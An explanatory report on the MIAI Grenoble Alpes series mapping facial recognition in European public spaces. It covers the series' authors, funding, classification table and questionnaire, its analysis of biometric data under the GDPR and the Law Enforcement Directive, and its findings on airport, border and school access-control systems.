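# The MIAI Grenoble Alpes reports on facial recognition in European public spaces

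## Who made the reports and what was published

*Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe* (2022), by Christakis, Bannelier and colleagues, is a series of reports on how police forces, public bodies and companies in the European Union and the United Kingdom use software that recognises or analyses faces, and on how data protection law applies to each use. The project is called MAPFRE for short. The team, made up of lawyers and computer scientists, planned six reports and published the first three in May 2022. In those three, they define the terms, sort the uses into categories and study authorisation in detail. Authorisation means checking people's faces before letting them into a place or giving them a service. The team left police use for later reports and covers it only briefly in the first three.

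### The problem the authors set out to solve

The project began from a complaint, set out in Part 1, that journalists, activists and politicians tended to treat "facial recognition" as a single thing. But the term covers both a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in her passport and a police van whose cameras scan everyone crossing a London street.

CNIL, France's data protection authority (DPA), had made the same complaint in 2019, when some French companies and politicians were pressing for trials of the technology and others wanted a moratorium or a ban. It published an opinion that November and an English version, *Facial recognition* (2019), in December. CNIL objected that people spoke of facial recognition in the singular although the issues vary from use to use, for example in how much control people keep over their data. It warned that anyone who generalised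 from a few well-established uses would easily jump to conclusions. CNIL also distinguished facial recognition from other camera technology. An ordinary surveillance camera doesn't recognise anyone, and a "smart" camera that detects abnormal behaviour or facial emotions is not typically a biometric system, though CNIL thought such cameras raised important questions of their own. It wanted the technology examined use by use: "Behind the catch-all term, there are multiple use cases." It also said that trials needed a rigorous experimental method and that nobody should run them to get the public accustomed to intrusive surveillance.

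Loose terms made a joint opinion of June 2021 hard to interpret. In it, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban on AI that recognises human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". Christakis and colleagues point out that, read literally, this would forbid even checking a person's face against their own identity document. But the preceding paragraph of the opinion dealt only with live identification by the police, and Christakis and colleagues could not tell whether the regulators meant the wider ban or only a ban on that police use.

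The wording mattered because politicians and campaigners were drafting proposals at the time. In France, MPs of the governing party wanted a law that would permit trials, and in May 2022 the Senate unanimously adopted a report in favour of three years of experiments. Reclaim Your Face, a campaign by dozens of NGOs, sought a ban on "biometric mass surveillance". Its official EU petition needed a million signatures and had 70,668 when Part 1 went to press. Germany's new coalition government also wanted European law to exclude biometric recognition in public spaces.

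The authors also complained that nobody had thoroughly studied how the existing rules on facial recognition worked in practice, even though legislators were debating new ones in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. Such a study could have drawn on operators' legal and technical documents, regulators' opinions and court rulings.

### Authors, dates and the missing parts

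Theodore Christakis, professor of law at Université Grenoble Alpes, led the project. His co-authors were Karine Bannelier, associate professor of international law at the same university, and Claude Castelluccia and Daniel Le Métayer, both from the privacy team at Inria, France's national institute for computer science. Castelluccia is a research director at Inria. Le Métayer was also a research director there until January 2022 and then became an independent consultant. Alexandre Lodie, Stephanie Celis Juarez, Coralie Pison-Hindawi and Anaïs Trotry contributed.

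The reports were published under the name of the Chair on the Legal and Regulatory Implications of Artificial Intelligence, a group of specialists in law, economics, security and computer science who study the legal questions AI raises. The chair is part of MIAI, the Multidisciplinary Institute in Artificial Intelligence at Université Grenoble Alpes.

Work started in June 2021, and the reports cover events up to April 2022. The plan and its outcome were as follows.

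| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political context, definitions, scope and method | Out on 16 May 2022 |
| 2 | Classification of the uses | Out on 17 May 2022 |
| 3 | Facial recognition for authorisation | Out on 23 May 2022 |
| 4 | Identifying individuals in criminal investigations | Apparently unpublished |
| 5 | Large-scale face matching, including live police use | Apparently unpublished |
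| 6 | Face analysis, general conclusions and recommendations | Apparently unpublished |
| Final volume | Detailed studies of 25 cases, due straight after Part 6 | Apparently unpublished |

Searches of three sites where the remaining parts would be expected found no Part 4, 5 or 6 and no volume of cases, so these have apparently not been published. In August 2026 the chair's own page on the subject, *Facial Recognition*, listed nothing from the series after Part 3, only two articles from January 2023 and one from June 2025. HAL, the French open archive for research, has records of Part 1 and of *Facial recognition for authorisation purposes (part 3)*. SSRN, a repository much used by legal scholars, has Part 1, a 44-page paper that Christakis and colleagues posted on 18 May 2022. It is unclear whether the authors gave up the remaining parts or still have them in draft. In one of the January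 2023 articles, Christakis and Lodie cover some of the material meant for Part 4 by discussing a ruling by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on facial recognition in criminal investigations.

The gap is easy to miss because the outline at the end of Part 1 describes Parts 4 and 5 in the present tense, as if they existed. In Part 2, Christakis and colleagues say that Parts 4 and 5 will address the dispute over whether the law should distinguish between police matching faces live and matching them afterwards. Their footnotes cite the 25 case studies as "forthcoming".

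### Funding and independence

The authors call their study independent. It was publicly funded, through MIAI and a grant from the French national research agency. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank on data privacy where Christakis is a senior fellow, also supported it. In April 2021, shortly before the project started, the chair ran a workshop on facial recognition in association with Microsoft.

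Four people outside the team reviewed a draft. Peter Fussey is a professor at the University of Essex who works on human rights and technology. The other three worked for the European Commission, which wrote the draft AI Act that the reports discuss. Irina Orssich headed the Commission's AI policy sector, and Isabelle Hupont-Torres and Emilia Gomez-Gutierrez worked at its Joint Research Centre. The authors take responsibility for any errors and say their views are not necessarily those of MIAI or the Future of Privacy Forum.

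The tie to CNIL is closer. Castelluccia became a member of the authority in August 2021. A note in each report explains that the work began before his appointment, that he did it at Inria and MIAI independently of his role at CNIL, and that the opinions in the reports do not necessarily reflect CNIL's position. The work did begin before he joined, but only about two of the project's eleven months had passed by then. The authors also take their approach from CNIL's 2019 opinion and, in Part 3, assess its decisions on French schools and airports.

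The authors criticize the definition of biometric data that the Commission carried over into its draft. They also worry that CNIL's reservations may prevent French airports from offering face-based boarding while Frankfurt and Munich offer it under the same EU law. The text therefore does not read as advocacy for either institution, but its authors were close to the regulators, so it is not an outsider's view of them.

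### Earlier surveys

Other researchers had already collected European cases. Christakis and colleagues call *La Reconnaissance Faciale dans l’espace public* (Lequesne Roth, Kimri and Legros, 2021) the most extensive report on the subject and praise its basic information on uses and law. However, they object that it puts every case under the single label "facial recognition" and does not analyse the legal features, technical features and risks of each kind separately.

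That may be slightly unfair to the earlier work. Part 1 also links to a related study in English, *New Surveillance Technologies in Public Spaces*, published in 2021 by the Urban Agenda for the EU, a programme of cooperation between cities, governments and EU institutions. It includes a section on functionalities, a discussion of mismatches and bias, and separate accounts of Nice, Berlin and Athens. MAPFRE seems to differ from it mainly in thoroughness.

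Campaigners produced the other surveys that Christakis and colleagues criticise, and those surveys covered a different subject. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of NGOs, published a report in 2020 on "biometric mass surveillance", with cases on fingerprints in identity cards and on the Pegasus spyware. The Green group in the European Parliament commissioned two more. Greens/EFA's *Facial recognition in European cities* presents one such study as a mapping of current practice with seven case studies, and recalls that the group has long called for a ban. According to Christakis and colleagues, the first of the group's two studies also covered apps that enforced quarantine at home, and the second extended to biometric passports and video surveillance in general. They accept that this follows from the subject the campaigners chose, but argue that a legislator cannot learn much from such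 a collection about facial recognition in public spaces in particular.

The authors promised, "for the first time", a detailed study of each category of use separately. They meant to compare the positions of regulators and courts across countries and to find out whether anyone had assessed a system's risks beforehand or measured afterwards whether it worked. In an earlier methodological paper, *Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition*, Castelluccia and Le Métayer had already welcomed a public debate and asked for more rigour in it. The team kept the promise for authorisation, and Christakis and colleagues write in Part 3 that they know of no other detailed study of that use. The team did not keep it for police use, where the published parts lack, for instance, the analysis promised in Part 1 of the German federal police's experiment at Berlin Südkreuz station.

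### How a photograph becomes protected data

All the legal arguments in the reports depend on what happens to an image of a face after someone captures it. To recognise a person, software first turns the image into a face template, a numerical description of the face's distinctive features. In principle, a template is unique to one person and stays valid over time. The software then compares the template with one or more others. The result is probabilistic, so a search through a police database, for example, may return several people, each with a score for how closely they match.

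Two EU laws govern such data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly in every member state and covers companies, schools, city councils and almost everyone else outside law enforcement. The Law Enforcement Directive (LED), which each member state has to write into national law, covers the police and other criminal justice authorities when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. The same kind of camera can therefore fall under the GDPR when a supermarket uses it to look for customers it has banned, and under the LED when the police use it to look for suspects. The authors included the UK because it kept rules close to the EU's after it left and because facial recognition is much more common there.

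Neither law defines facial recognition, but both define "biometric data" in the same words. The term means personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the unique identification of that person. Christakis and colleagues combine this definition with the articles on sensitive data to arrive at three steps.

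| What happens | Legal category | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| A camera records a recognisable face | Personal data | The ordinary rules of the GDPR or the LED |
| Software turns the face into a template that could serve for matching | Biometric data | Still only the ordinary rules |
| An operator uses the template to match faces and identify someone | Biometric data processed to identify a person | The special protections in Article 9 of the GDPR or Article 10 of the LED |

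Article 9 forbids the processing in the last row unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Article 10 allows it only where it is strictly necessary. "Identify" is used broadly here, since Part 3 applies Article 9 to gates that only confirm a claimed identity as well as to systems that search a whole database for a face.

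In France during the pandemic, the start-up Datakalab supplied the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes with software that counted how many people were wearing masks. CNIL accepted that the software made no templates and could not identify anyone, so it did not process biometric data. But the images still showed people, so CNIL held that the operators needed a legal basis under the ordinary rules of the GDPR.

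The authors find the definition of biometric data confusing. It ends with the words "such as facial images", although on their reading most facial images are not biometric data. A photograph usually contains more information about a person than the template made from it, yet the law ranks it lower. Even the template gets no extra protection until someone uses it to identify a person.

Part of the explanation may be political. The phrase "specific technical processing" entered the text in June 2015, when the member states' governments agreed their position in the Council. The authors suggest that governments may have wanted to keep their existing databases out of the special regime. The legal scholar Els Kindt, whom they cite, objects that, as a result, an archive of facial images stays under the ordinary rules until someone processes it biometrically, even though later identification would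 be impossible without it.

The three steps are an interpretation, which the authors admit others could dispute and courts may have to settle. No EU legislation explains what "specific technical processing" means. The authors rely on CNIL, which takes it to mean creating templates for matching, and on January 2020 guidance in which the EDPB told operators to consider the nature of the data, the means of processing and the purpose. By spring 2022, legislators working on the AI Act were proposing to change the definition or add a second one.

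## How the reports classify and examine a use of facial recognition

Data protection law puts a passport gate and a police camera searching a crowd in the same, most protected category, so it does little to distinguish between uses of facial recognition. Christakis and colleagues therefore devised their own method, set out in Parts 1 and 2. They check whether a use falls within the study's scope, place it in a classification table and answer a long questionnaire about it. They also set criteria for choosing 25 cases to study this way. Anyone can apply the scope rules, the table and the questionnaire to a single system. The choice of cases matters when drawing conclusions about Europe as a whole.

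### Step 1: Decide whether the use is in scope

The study covers systems that process images of faces captured in public spaces in the EU or the UK. It includes face analysis, in which software infers traits such as age, emotion or mask wearing without matching the face to another. The authors do not count this as facial recognition in the strict sense, but include it because it also raises legal and ethical questions and may put people's rights at risk. The study excludes ordinary video surveillance and software that analyses a person's voice, gait or other non-facial behaviour.

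The reports start from the definition of "public spaces" in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which covered any physical place open to the public, whoever owns it. This includes streets, shops, cinemas and most transport infrastructure, but not homes, offices, factories, private clubs or websites. A place can require a ticket or set an age limit and still be public. The reports therefore leave out people unlocking their phones with their faces and a Polish scheme that used facial recognition to check that people were quarantining at home.

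The authors then divide public spaces into three kinds:

- Open spaces, such as streets, train stations and supermarkets, which anyone may enter unconditionally and, in principle, anonymously.
- Restricted spaces, such as stadiums and theatres, which anyone may enter on meeting a condition. Visitors usually have to show a ticket but not prove who they are.
- Closed spaces, such as schools, which only a fixed group may enter.

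This division helps show what facial recognition changes for the people concerned. A supermarket that scans its customers for people it has banned identifies people where nobody normally has to give a name, whereas passengers at an airport boarding gate already have to identify themselves.

Schools fit the definition poorly, and the reports acknowledge that it is disputable whether a closed space is "publicly accessible". The reports include schools because all children have a right to education, so schools are in principle open to every child. Schools in the UK, Sweden and France had also tried to use facial recognition, and the reports treat these attempts as worth studying. Two of the seven access cases in Part 3 come from schools.

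The study includes the UK partly because several of the cases began before it left the EU, and partly to compare EU regulators with the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, whose attitude Christakis and colleagues describe as seemingly "flexible". According to them, the EU had a de facto moratorium on live police use, while British police had used the technology for years. The main exceptions in the EU were a few experiments with people who had consented. British supermarkets also used facial recognition to enforce bans, whereas EU regulators had often stopped similar attempts. Use in Britain has continued since, and in 2026 a court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition, as the force announced in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

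### Step 2: Place it in the classification table

In Part 2, Christakis and colleagues break a facial recognition system down into stages, of which comparing faces is only one. They use the example of two high schools in the south of France, where the regional authority wanted to experiment with the technology at the entrance. A student presents a badge, and a camera takes a picture. The badge reader supplies an identity number. The software compares the picture with the one registered under that number and returns 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. After a match, the system checks whether the person with that number may enter. The application also includes the staff who run the system and the procedures they follow. Christakis and colleagues want a risk analysis to cover all of this, because a blurred picture or a badly kept database can cause harm even when the comparison works well.

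The table classifies each use by one of three functions. Verification compares two faces, identification compares one face with a set of faces, and face analysis involves no comparison with another face.

The table also gives the number of faces involved. "1" is a single face, "N" is the faces of everyone present in a place, and "M" is the faces in a database or on a list. M may cover the passengers on one flight, 1,200 people on a watchlist or the millions of people in a national police file. The table below is a condensed version, with one of the authors' examples in each row.

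| Function | Purpose | Captured faces | Reference faces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face verification | Authorisation with a biometric token, such as a passport | 1 | 1 | PARAFE passport gates at French borders |
| Face verification | Authorisation with an ID token, such as a badge | 1 | 1 (in M) | High schools in southern France |
| Individual identification | Finding out who an unknown person is | 1 | M | TAJ, a French police file |
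| Individual identification | Authorisation without a token | 1 | M | MONA boarding system in French airports |
| Large-scale face matching | Surveillance of an open or restricted place | N | M (or 1) | London's Metropolitan Police |
| Targeted face tracking | Following someone through an area | N | 1 (or M) | Nice Carnival trial |
| Face analysis | Categorisation or emotion recognition | 1 or N | None | Datakalab mask detection |

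A passport contains the traveller's reference image. The badges used in the high schools contain only an identifier that points to one image in a database, so the table has "1 (in M)" for the high schools. MONA needs neither a passport nor a badge, because it searches for the passenger's face among those of the people enrolled for the flight.

The reports record both function and purpose because neither determines the other. Police can use identification to name a suspect in one photograph, or to check thousands of people crossing a road against a watchlist. The technical operation is the same in both cases, since the software compares each captured face with the reference faces one by one. The reports separate the two uses because they affect people's rights differently.

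An operator can achieve the same purpose with different functions. A stadium that admits only authorised visitors can check each visitor's face against a card they present, or it can store every authorised visitor's template and search the whole collection at the gate. In a 2008 opinion cited in the reports, the Belgian data protection authority drew attention to this choice and recommended verification for checking a claimed identity. Many writers treat "verification" and "authentication" as synonyms, but the Belgian regulator objected that authentication is the aim and that either function can achieve it. Christakis and colleagues mostly use "verification" to avoid the confusion.

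In some rows of the table, the numbers of faces compared are not enough to classify a use. Police who scan a square for one missing child compare N faces with 1, and so do police who follow one suspect from camera to camera. The table classifies the first use as large-scale matching and the second as targeted tracking, so the classification must also depend on the purpose.

The reports classify a use of facial recognition as "large-scale" whenever the system makes templates of everyone present to compare them with a list, even if it immediately deletes the templates of people who don't match.

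A "1" in the table can also be misleading, because it describes a single check and doesn't show how often the operator repeats it. In Part 3, Christakis and colleagues ask whether an access system needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written study of a system's risks to people, made before anyone uses it. The GDPR requires one for, among other things, "large scale" processing of sensitive data. They argue that one-to-one checks can be large-scale too, since PARAFE repeats the check for a very large number of international passengers, and they conclude that almost all uses of facial recognition need a DPIA.

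The table has no column for whether the matching happens live or afterwards, although the draft AI Act relied heavily on that distinction. The MIAI reports say that scale is often more significant.

### An illustration with numbers

A hypothetical calculation shows why scale matters. Suppose the software makes one false match per million comparisons of different people. Neither this rate nor the results below come from the reports.

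| | Scanning a street | Searching for one police photo |
|---|---|---|
| Captured faces | 10,000 | 1 |
| Reference faces | 1,200 | 10 million |
| Comparisons | 12 million | 10 million |
| Expected false matches | 12 | 10 |

The expected number of errors is similar, although the police scan 10,000 people in the street and search for only one person with the photo. An error in the street may lead officers to stop a passer-by who resembles someone on the list, while an error with the photo may lead investigators to suspect someone whose picture is already in the database and who may never have been near the crime.

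The database size is realistic. TAJ holds up to nine million frontal portraits, according to a 2026 parliamentary question in France's Assemblée nationale. The photo search therefore compares one captured face with the portraits of millions of people, whom the "captured faces" column does not count.

The calculation follows a standard model in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022), a technical note from the US standards institute, which tests face recognition software. If *f* is the rate of false matches per comparison and *M* is the number of reference faces, the chance that one search produces at least one false match is

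1 − (1 − *f*)^*M*

When *f* is much smaller than 1/*M*, this is roughly *M* × *f*. Each passer-by in the example therefore has about a 0.12% chance of triggering a false match, and 10,000 passers-by produce about 12 false matches. The approximation doesn't work for the photo search, where *M* × *f* is 10, because a probability can't exceed 1. The full formula gives more than 99.99%, so investigators should expect a false match in almost every search.

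NIST warns that the model does not fit a significant minority of search programs, some of which keep the error rate steady however large the database is. The rate also varies between demographic groups, so the number of false matches for a group depends on how many of its members are on the list and how often the operator searches for people from that group.

Real systems can make far fewer than one error per million comparisons. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records the force's use of live facial recognition from January to mid-October, with watchlists of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 people. At Oxford Circus on 12 February, the cameras captured an estimated 41,000 faces and the watchlist had 17,282 entries, which makes about 709 million comparisons. The assumed rate would have produced about 700 false matches. The force recorded none, and most of its other deployments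 also had none.

These figures leave out the people on the list whom the cameras missed, because the force doesn't count them. It does give its threshold, which operators set to determine how similar two faces must be before the system raises an alert. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the list. A low overall rate may also hide differences between groups. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reported that more than three million scans in London had produced ten false alerts, eight of them for people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant.

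### Step 3: Answer the questionnaire

Two uses in the same row of the table can still differ in legally important ways. French law allows specially authorised officers to search TAJ during an investigation. But Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* (2026) described an investigation by the news outlet Disclose, which found that police were also using it in identity checks, where the law forbids it. A minister said in April 2026 that the practice was banned and that officers had instructions to stop. According to another question in the Assemblée nationale, a later investigation found several officers who admitted using the function every day on their work phones. The table would put this kind of identity check in the same row as a search for a suspect, because both compare one face with M, in the same database and for the police.

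The questionnaire in the annex to Part 1 can separate them, starting with factual questions. The researcher notes the category from the table, the country and place, the dates, and whether the system is a trial or permanent. If the system is temporary, the researcher also notes whether the operator planned in advance how to remove the cameras and erase the data. The researcher then names the vendor and the "data controller", the body legally responsible for the processing, and finds out whether anyone has published the system's performance or the data used to build it.

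The reports examine databases particularly closely. They cover whether the operator used an existing database or created a new one, and who decides which people are added or removed. They also cover whether people can find out if they are in the database and have their data removed if it is there illegally. These details matter for a watchlist because someone wrongly placed on it may be stopped even if the software makes no mistake.

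The second part of the questionnaire deals with the law. If the operator relied on consent, the researcher records how people gave it and what alternative was available to those who refused. Otherwise the researcher looks for another legal basis, such as a specific statute. Then come necessity and proportionality, which in practice means asking what legitimate aim the operator had and whether it had considered a less intrusive way to achieve it. Further questions cover bias and the general principles of data protection:

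- Purpose limitation: did the operator guarantee that it would not use the data for anything else?
- Data minimisation: did it limit the data to what it needed?
- Accuracy: did it take steps to keep the data correct?
- Storage limitation: did it limit how long it kept them?
- Integrity and confidentiality: did it protect them?

Most of these topics include the same follow-up questions about whether campaigners or the people affected challenged the operator, and whether a regulator or court took a position. This lets readers compare countries. If a French and a Spanish airport make similar promises about deleting templates and only one regulator objects, the difference will show up under the same heading.

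The third part covers safeguards beyond the legal minimum, along with some legal duties. The researcher asks how the operator informed people, whether it prepared and published a DPIA, whether it consulted the regulator and whether it followed the advice. The researcher also asks what form human oversight took and how "meaningful" it was. The last question matters because the person in charge of the final decision may in practice accept whatever the software suggests.

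The most demanding questions are about evaluation. The researcher has to establish who tested the system and whether they did so in a laboratory or in the place where it was used. The researcher also asks whether the test covered the whole system or only the algorithm, whether it measured errors for different genders and skin colours, and how easily someone could fool the system. Because a system can match faces accurately and still fail to achieve its purpose, the researcher separately asks whether it did so, for example by reducing crime or finding missing people.

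The questionnaire doesn't produce a score or weight the answers, so two researchers could fill it in identically and still disagree about whether the use was acceptable. Many answers will also be "unknown". Even for the seven access cases, the MIAI researchers often couldn't find out whether anyone had prepared a DPIA or evaluated the system.

### Step 4: Choose the cases

Christakis and colleagues knew of dozens of actual or planned uses and chose 25 for the full questionnaire, using criteria they give in Part 1. They looked for important cases that represented the different categories in the table, and for similar cases in different countries, to see whether regulators agreed. They also considered how much information was available, whether they could obtain a regulator's opinion, and whether there were court rulings, evaluation reports or other useful documents. In some countries, regulators'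 opinions become public only after someone files an access-to-information request.

They examined about a dozen further cases extensively but didn't plan to publish full studies of them.

### Where the method can mislead

The criteria favour well-documented cases, which is reasonable for a legal study because nobody can answer the questionnaire without documents. But secretive uses are under-represented as a result, since a system that a company or police force installed quietly had little chance of being chosen unless a regulator or journalist noticed it. The preference for cases with regulators' opinions probably also favours contested uses, so readers might conclude that European regulators intervene more often than they do.

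The sample therefore can't show how common any use is. In Part 3, Christakis and colleagues nevertheless call authorisation "by far" the most widespread use of facial recognition in public and private spaces. They may be right, but they don't give a count. They base the claim on the considerable number of cases they found, and also mention a survey of 130 start-ups around the world, 68% of which were developing products for authentication. Because the survey covers products in development, it is weak evidence of what operators in Europe had installed.

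Some rows of the table are also very broad. The row for face analysis includes both Datakalab, which counted masks for statistics, and iBorderCtrl, a project in Hungary, Greece and Latvia that included software to look for signs of lying. A traveller wrongly flagged as a liar could face serious consequences, while a mistake in the mask count doesn't affect the person counted.

Christakis and colleagues say that the table is not comprehensive. It covers the main functions and purposes they had found in European public spaces so far, and an operator may combine several of them. Because of an editing mistake, the introduction to the table lists four sections, including one on "face clustering", but the table and the text that follows have only three, with nothing on clustering. The term usually means sorting a collection of images into groups that seem to show the same person, without knowing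 who that person is. The table therefore has no row for such a system, for instance one that sorts hours of video by the people who appear in it.

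## What the reports found about access control and police use

Part 3 covers seven cases of authorisation, in which people show their faces to cross a border, enter a building, board a plane or pay for lunch. The table gives the function each system used, as listed in Biometric Update's *‘Consent is not almighty’*, and the legal basis its operator claimed.

| Case | Use | Function | Legal basis |
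|---|---|---|---|
| PARAFE | Border gates at French airports and stations | Verification | French law |
| Schools in southern France | Entrances of two high schools | Verification | Consent |
| UK school canteens | Payment in nine schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland | Identification | Consent |
| Molenbeek stadium | Fast lane for a Belgian football club's season-ticket holders | Identification | Consent |
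| MONA | Checkpoints at Lyon airport | Identification | Consent |
| AENA | Trials at three Spanish airports | Identification | Consent |
| Star Alliance | Security and boarding at four German and Austrian airports | Identification | Consent |

### Legal basis: consent or a law

Six of the operators relied on explicit consent, one of the exceptions to the GDPR's ban on identifying people by their face templates. The French state instead runs PARAFE under the exception for substantial public interest, which requires a law authorising the processing.

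Travellers can choose between a PARAFE gate and a border officer, so the system is voluntary. Christakis and colleagues distinguish this from consent, because the state doesn't have to prove that each traveller's choice was free, specific, informed and explicit. The state could also change the law to make the gates compulsory, although this would affect any judgement of whether the system was proportionate. An airline that relies on consent can't make facial recognition compulsory, because consent is invalid when people have no real choice.

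People have a real choice about facial recognition only if there is a usable alternative. At Molenbeek, supporters who didn't want to take part could use other gates. MONA's camera stayed off until the passenger accepted the terms, and passengers could return to the ordinary route at any stage. CNIL insisted that switching back must not cause them major inconvenience. The MIAI researchers knew of no regulator that had stopped an access system in a public space for lack of an alternative, but they warned that operators who adopt the technology to save on staff may neglect the ordinary route.

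In the French schools, offering an alternative to facial recognition was not enough to make consent valid. The Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region decided in December 2018 to run the trial and planned to ask students, or the parents of minors, to sign a consent form. Students who refused would face no consequences. CNIL objected in October 2019. On 27 February 2020, the Administrative Court of Marseille held that a signature did not sufficiently guarantee free consent, because the people running the schools had authority over the students. That reasoning depends more on the relationship than on age, so it would seem to cover students who had turned 18. The Swedish regulator argued similarly in 2019 about a school in Skellefteå that used facial recognition to take attendance. It rejected the students' consent because they depended on the school for their grades and future prospects, and it fined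 the municipality 200,000 kronor, about €20,000.

British regulators were more cautious. North Ayrshire Council said that 97% of children or parents had agreed to the canteen system, which it introduced in October 2021. As of April 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office had not publicly called this consent invalid. It had asked organisations to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and the council had ended the trial.

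The reports contradict each other on whether the French school trial ever began. In Part 1, Christakis and colleagues write that the systems "were put in place in February 2019". In Part 3, they say the project "was never implemented", but they also list it among deployments that regulators and courts interrupted. Biometric Update's *French regulator clarifies facial recognition position* reported that CNIL "blocked the deployment" in October 2019. This suggests that students never used the system, but technicians may already have installed some equipment.

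### Necessity: school gates, boarding gates and lounges

An operator with a valid legal basis must still show that the face check is necessary and proportionate. Regulators usually ask whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same result. They also compare who benefits with who bears the harm. The Belgian regulator gave the example of a shoe shop that made all its employees scan their fingerprints to use the till. An Amsterdam court ruled against the shop in 2019. At a nuclear power plant, by contrast, biometric checks on relatively few employees would protect the whole population.

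CNIL thought badges would control access to the French schools well enough. The Marseille court also found that the region had not shown that badge checks, possibly combined with video surveillance, were inadequate. CNIL soon went further, citing face recognition at school gates as an example of uses "forbidden in our society".

CNIL accepted the MONA trial, although the same argument would seem to rule it out. Airport staff could already check passports and boarding passes by eye, and the operator mainly promised a smoother journey, along with more reliable identification. In May 2020, CNIL reasoned that biometric processing had to meet a specific need, but that even something close to a need for "comfort" could qualify if passengers consented.

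CNIL refused to let the airport extend the system to its passenger lounge because the lounge didn't have the same flow of people to manage, and automated kiosks could speed up entry. CNIL also feared that passengers who showed their faces even at optional stops would get used to it, and that the airport could trace their movements more closely.

A general rule is hard to derive from these decisions. Lounge passengers would have consented too, and the aim was convenience in both places. The main difference seems to be how many people the airport had to move through a checkpoint, but CNIL did not say how long a queue must be to justify scanning faces. Christakis and colleagues also cite the trial at Molenbeek, where the club wanted to save supporters a few minutes before kick-off, as a sign that the Belgian regulator accepted comfort as a need. This evidence is weaker because they found no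 published opinion on the trial, and the regulator may not have examined it closely.

For PARAFE, facial recognition was the less intrusive option. The original gates compared travellers' fingerprints with a central database. The new ones compare the traveller's face with their passport photo and keep neither image, so the state no longer needed the fingerprint database and had erased it by 2 April 2020.

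### The split over central databases

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, wants passengers to move through airports without repeatedly showing documents. Under its "One ID" plan, a passenger enrols with an identity document and a photo. Cameras at bag drop, security and boarding then compare the passenger's face with those of everyone enrolled. IATA proposed storing passengers' facial templates between journeys for "a reasonable period of time", with their consent, so that they would not have to enrol again for each trip. It argued that the risk was limited because reconstructing the photo from a stolen template would be extremely difficult.

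European regulators had advised against central biometric databases since 2003. Breaking into a database may expose everyone's template, while stealing a phone exposes only one person's, and people can't change their faces as they would a password. In its 2020 guidelines, the EDPB accepted central storage only where it was objectively necessary and only the person concerned held the key to decrypt the template.

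MONA didn't meet this standard, since the airport kept the templates on its own server until the plane took off. CNIL accepted this because the database was local, the storage was brief and the project was a time-limited experiment. It told the airport that a permanent version would have to give passengers control over their biometric data.

Operators in Spain and Germany kept data for longer. In a trial with the airline Iberia at Madrid airport, AENA, which runs Spain's airports, generally kept passengers registered for a year. To withdraw earlier, passengers had to email AENA a copy of their identity document and a recent photo. Star Alliance, a group of airlines, stored up to five pictures of each enrolled frequent flyer in a Microsoft cloud. It made the flyer's template available only to the relevant airport on the day of travel.

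Christakis and colleagues saw a risk that regulators would treat airports differently. But they had found only differences in practice, which don't prove that the regulators disagreed. A Star Alliance executive said the company had involved the German authorities, but the researchers found no published opinion from those authorities. They also couldn't find out whether the Spanish regulator had taken part in planning AENA's trials.

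### Missing evidence and the recommendations

The researchers confirmed that operators had prepared DPIAs in three of the seven cases: PARAFE, the French schools and MONA. They couldn't find out whether operators had done so in the other four. The operators in the three confirmed cases had shown their DPIAs to the regulator but hadn't published them.

The reports also found no published evaluation of any of the seven systems. This was to be expected for the schools and canteens, whose projects ended early, but the reports describe the lack of detailed public data on PARAFE as surprising. Journalists had reported in 2018 that its gates could mistakenly scan a face printed on a T-shirt. Thales, one of the suppliers, said a face check took 10 to 15 seconds, compared with 30 to 45 for fingerprints.

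Laboratory results can't replace independent evaluations, because accuracy depends heavily on the setting. In simulated boarding conditions, NIST found several programs at least 99.5% accurate at recognising passengers. *Government Use of Facial Recognition Technologies under European Law* (Kuhlmann, 2024) cites other NIST results in which the best system was 94.4% accurate on footage from boarding gates, while leading programs ranged from 36% to 87% at a sports venue, depending on the camera's position. The MIAI researchers came across no claims of discrimination in their seven cases, but they couldn't draw a firm conclusion without independent evaluations.

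Their recommendations to operators were:

- Accept the burden of proving that the system meets every requirement of the GDPR.
- Don't treat consent as sufficient, and keep the alternative as available and effective as the face check.
- Prepare a DPIA and publish at least an outline of it, leaving out trade secrets.
- Test the system in the place where people use it, and compare it with ordinary checks.

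The authors remark that operators already seem to prepare DPIAs in every case. Their own count doesn't support this.

The MIAI reports asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to settle how far operators may use central databases and how long they may keep the data. A lower priority was EDPB guidance on data protection impact assessments and evaluations. The reports also advised lawmakers to ensure that a broad ban would not accidentally prohibit access systems.

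### What regulators did next

The EDPB (2024) answered the database question in an opinion of 23 May 2024 on using facial recognition to move passengers through airports faster. It considered four ways of storing the template. The last column, which compares them with the designs in Part 3, is not part of the opinion.

| Where the template is stored | Can it comply with the GDPR? | Similar system |
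|---|---|---|
| In the passenger's own hands, for example on their phone | Yes | PARAFE, which uses the photo in the passport (but is a border check, so outside the opinion) |
| In a central database, with a key that only the passenger holds | Yes | None of the four airport cases |
| In a central database that the airport controls | No | MONA |
| In a cloud that the airline or its provider controls | No | Star Alliance |

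Balajawahar (2024) explains that the EDPB demanded a particularly strong justification for central storage because an operator might track passengers or a thief might impersonate them. The EDPB rejected the airport-controlled database even though it assumed that operators would typically keep the data for only 48 hours. Quick deletion alone would therefore not make a permanent version of MONA lawful. Pearl Cohen's *EDPB Opinion on Facial Recognition in Airports* makes clear that encryption doesn't solve the problem either if the airline controls the data.

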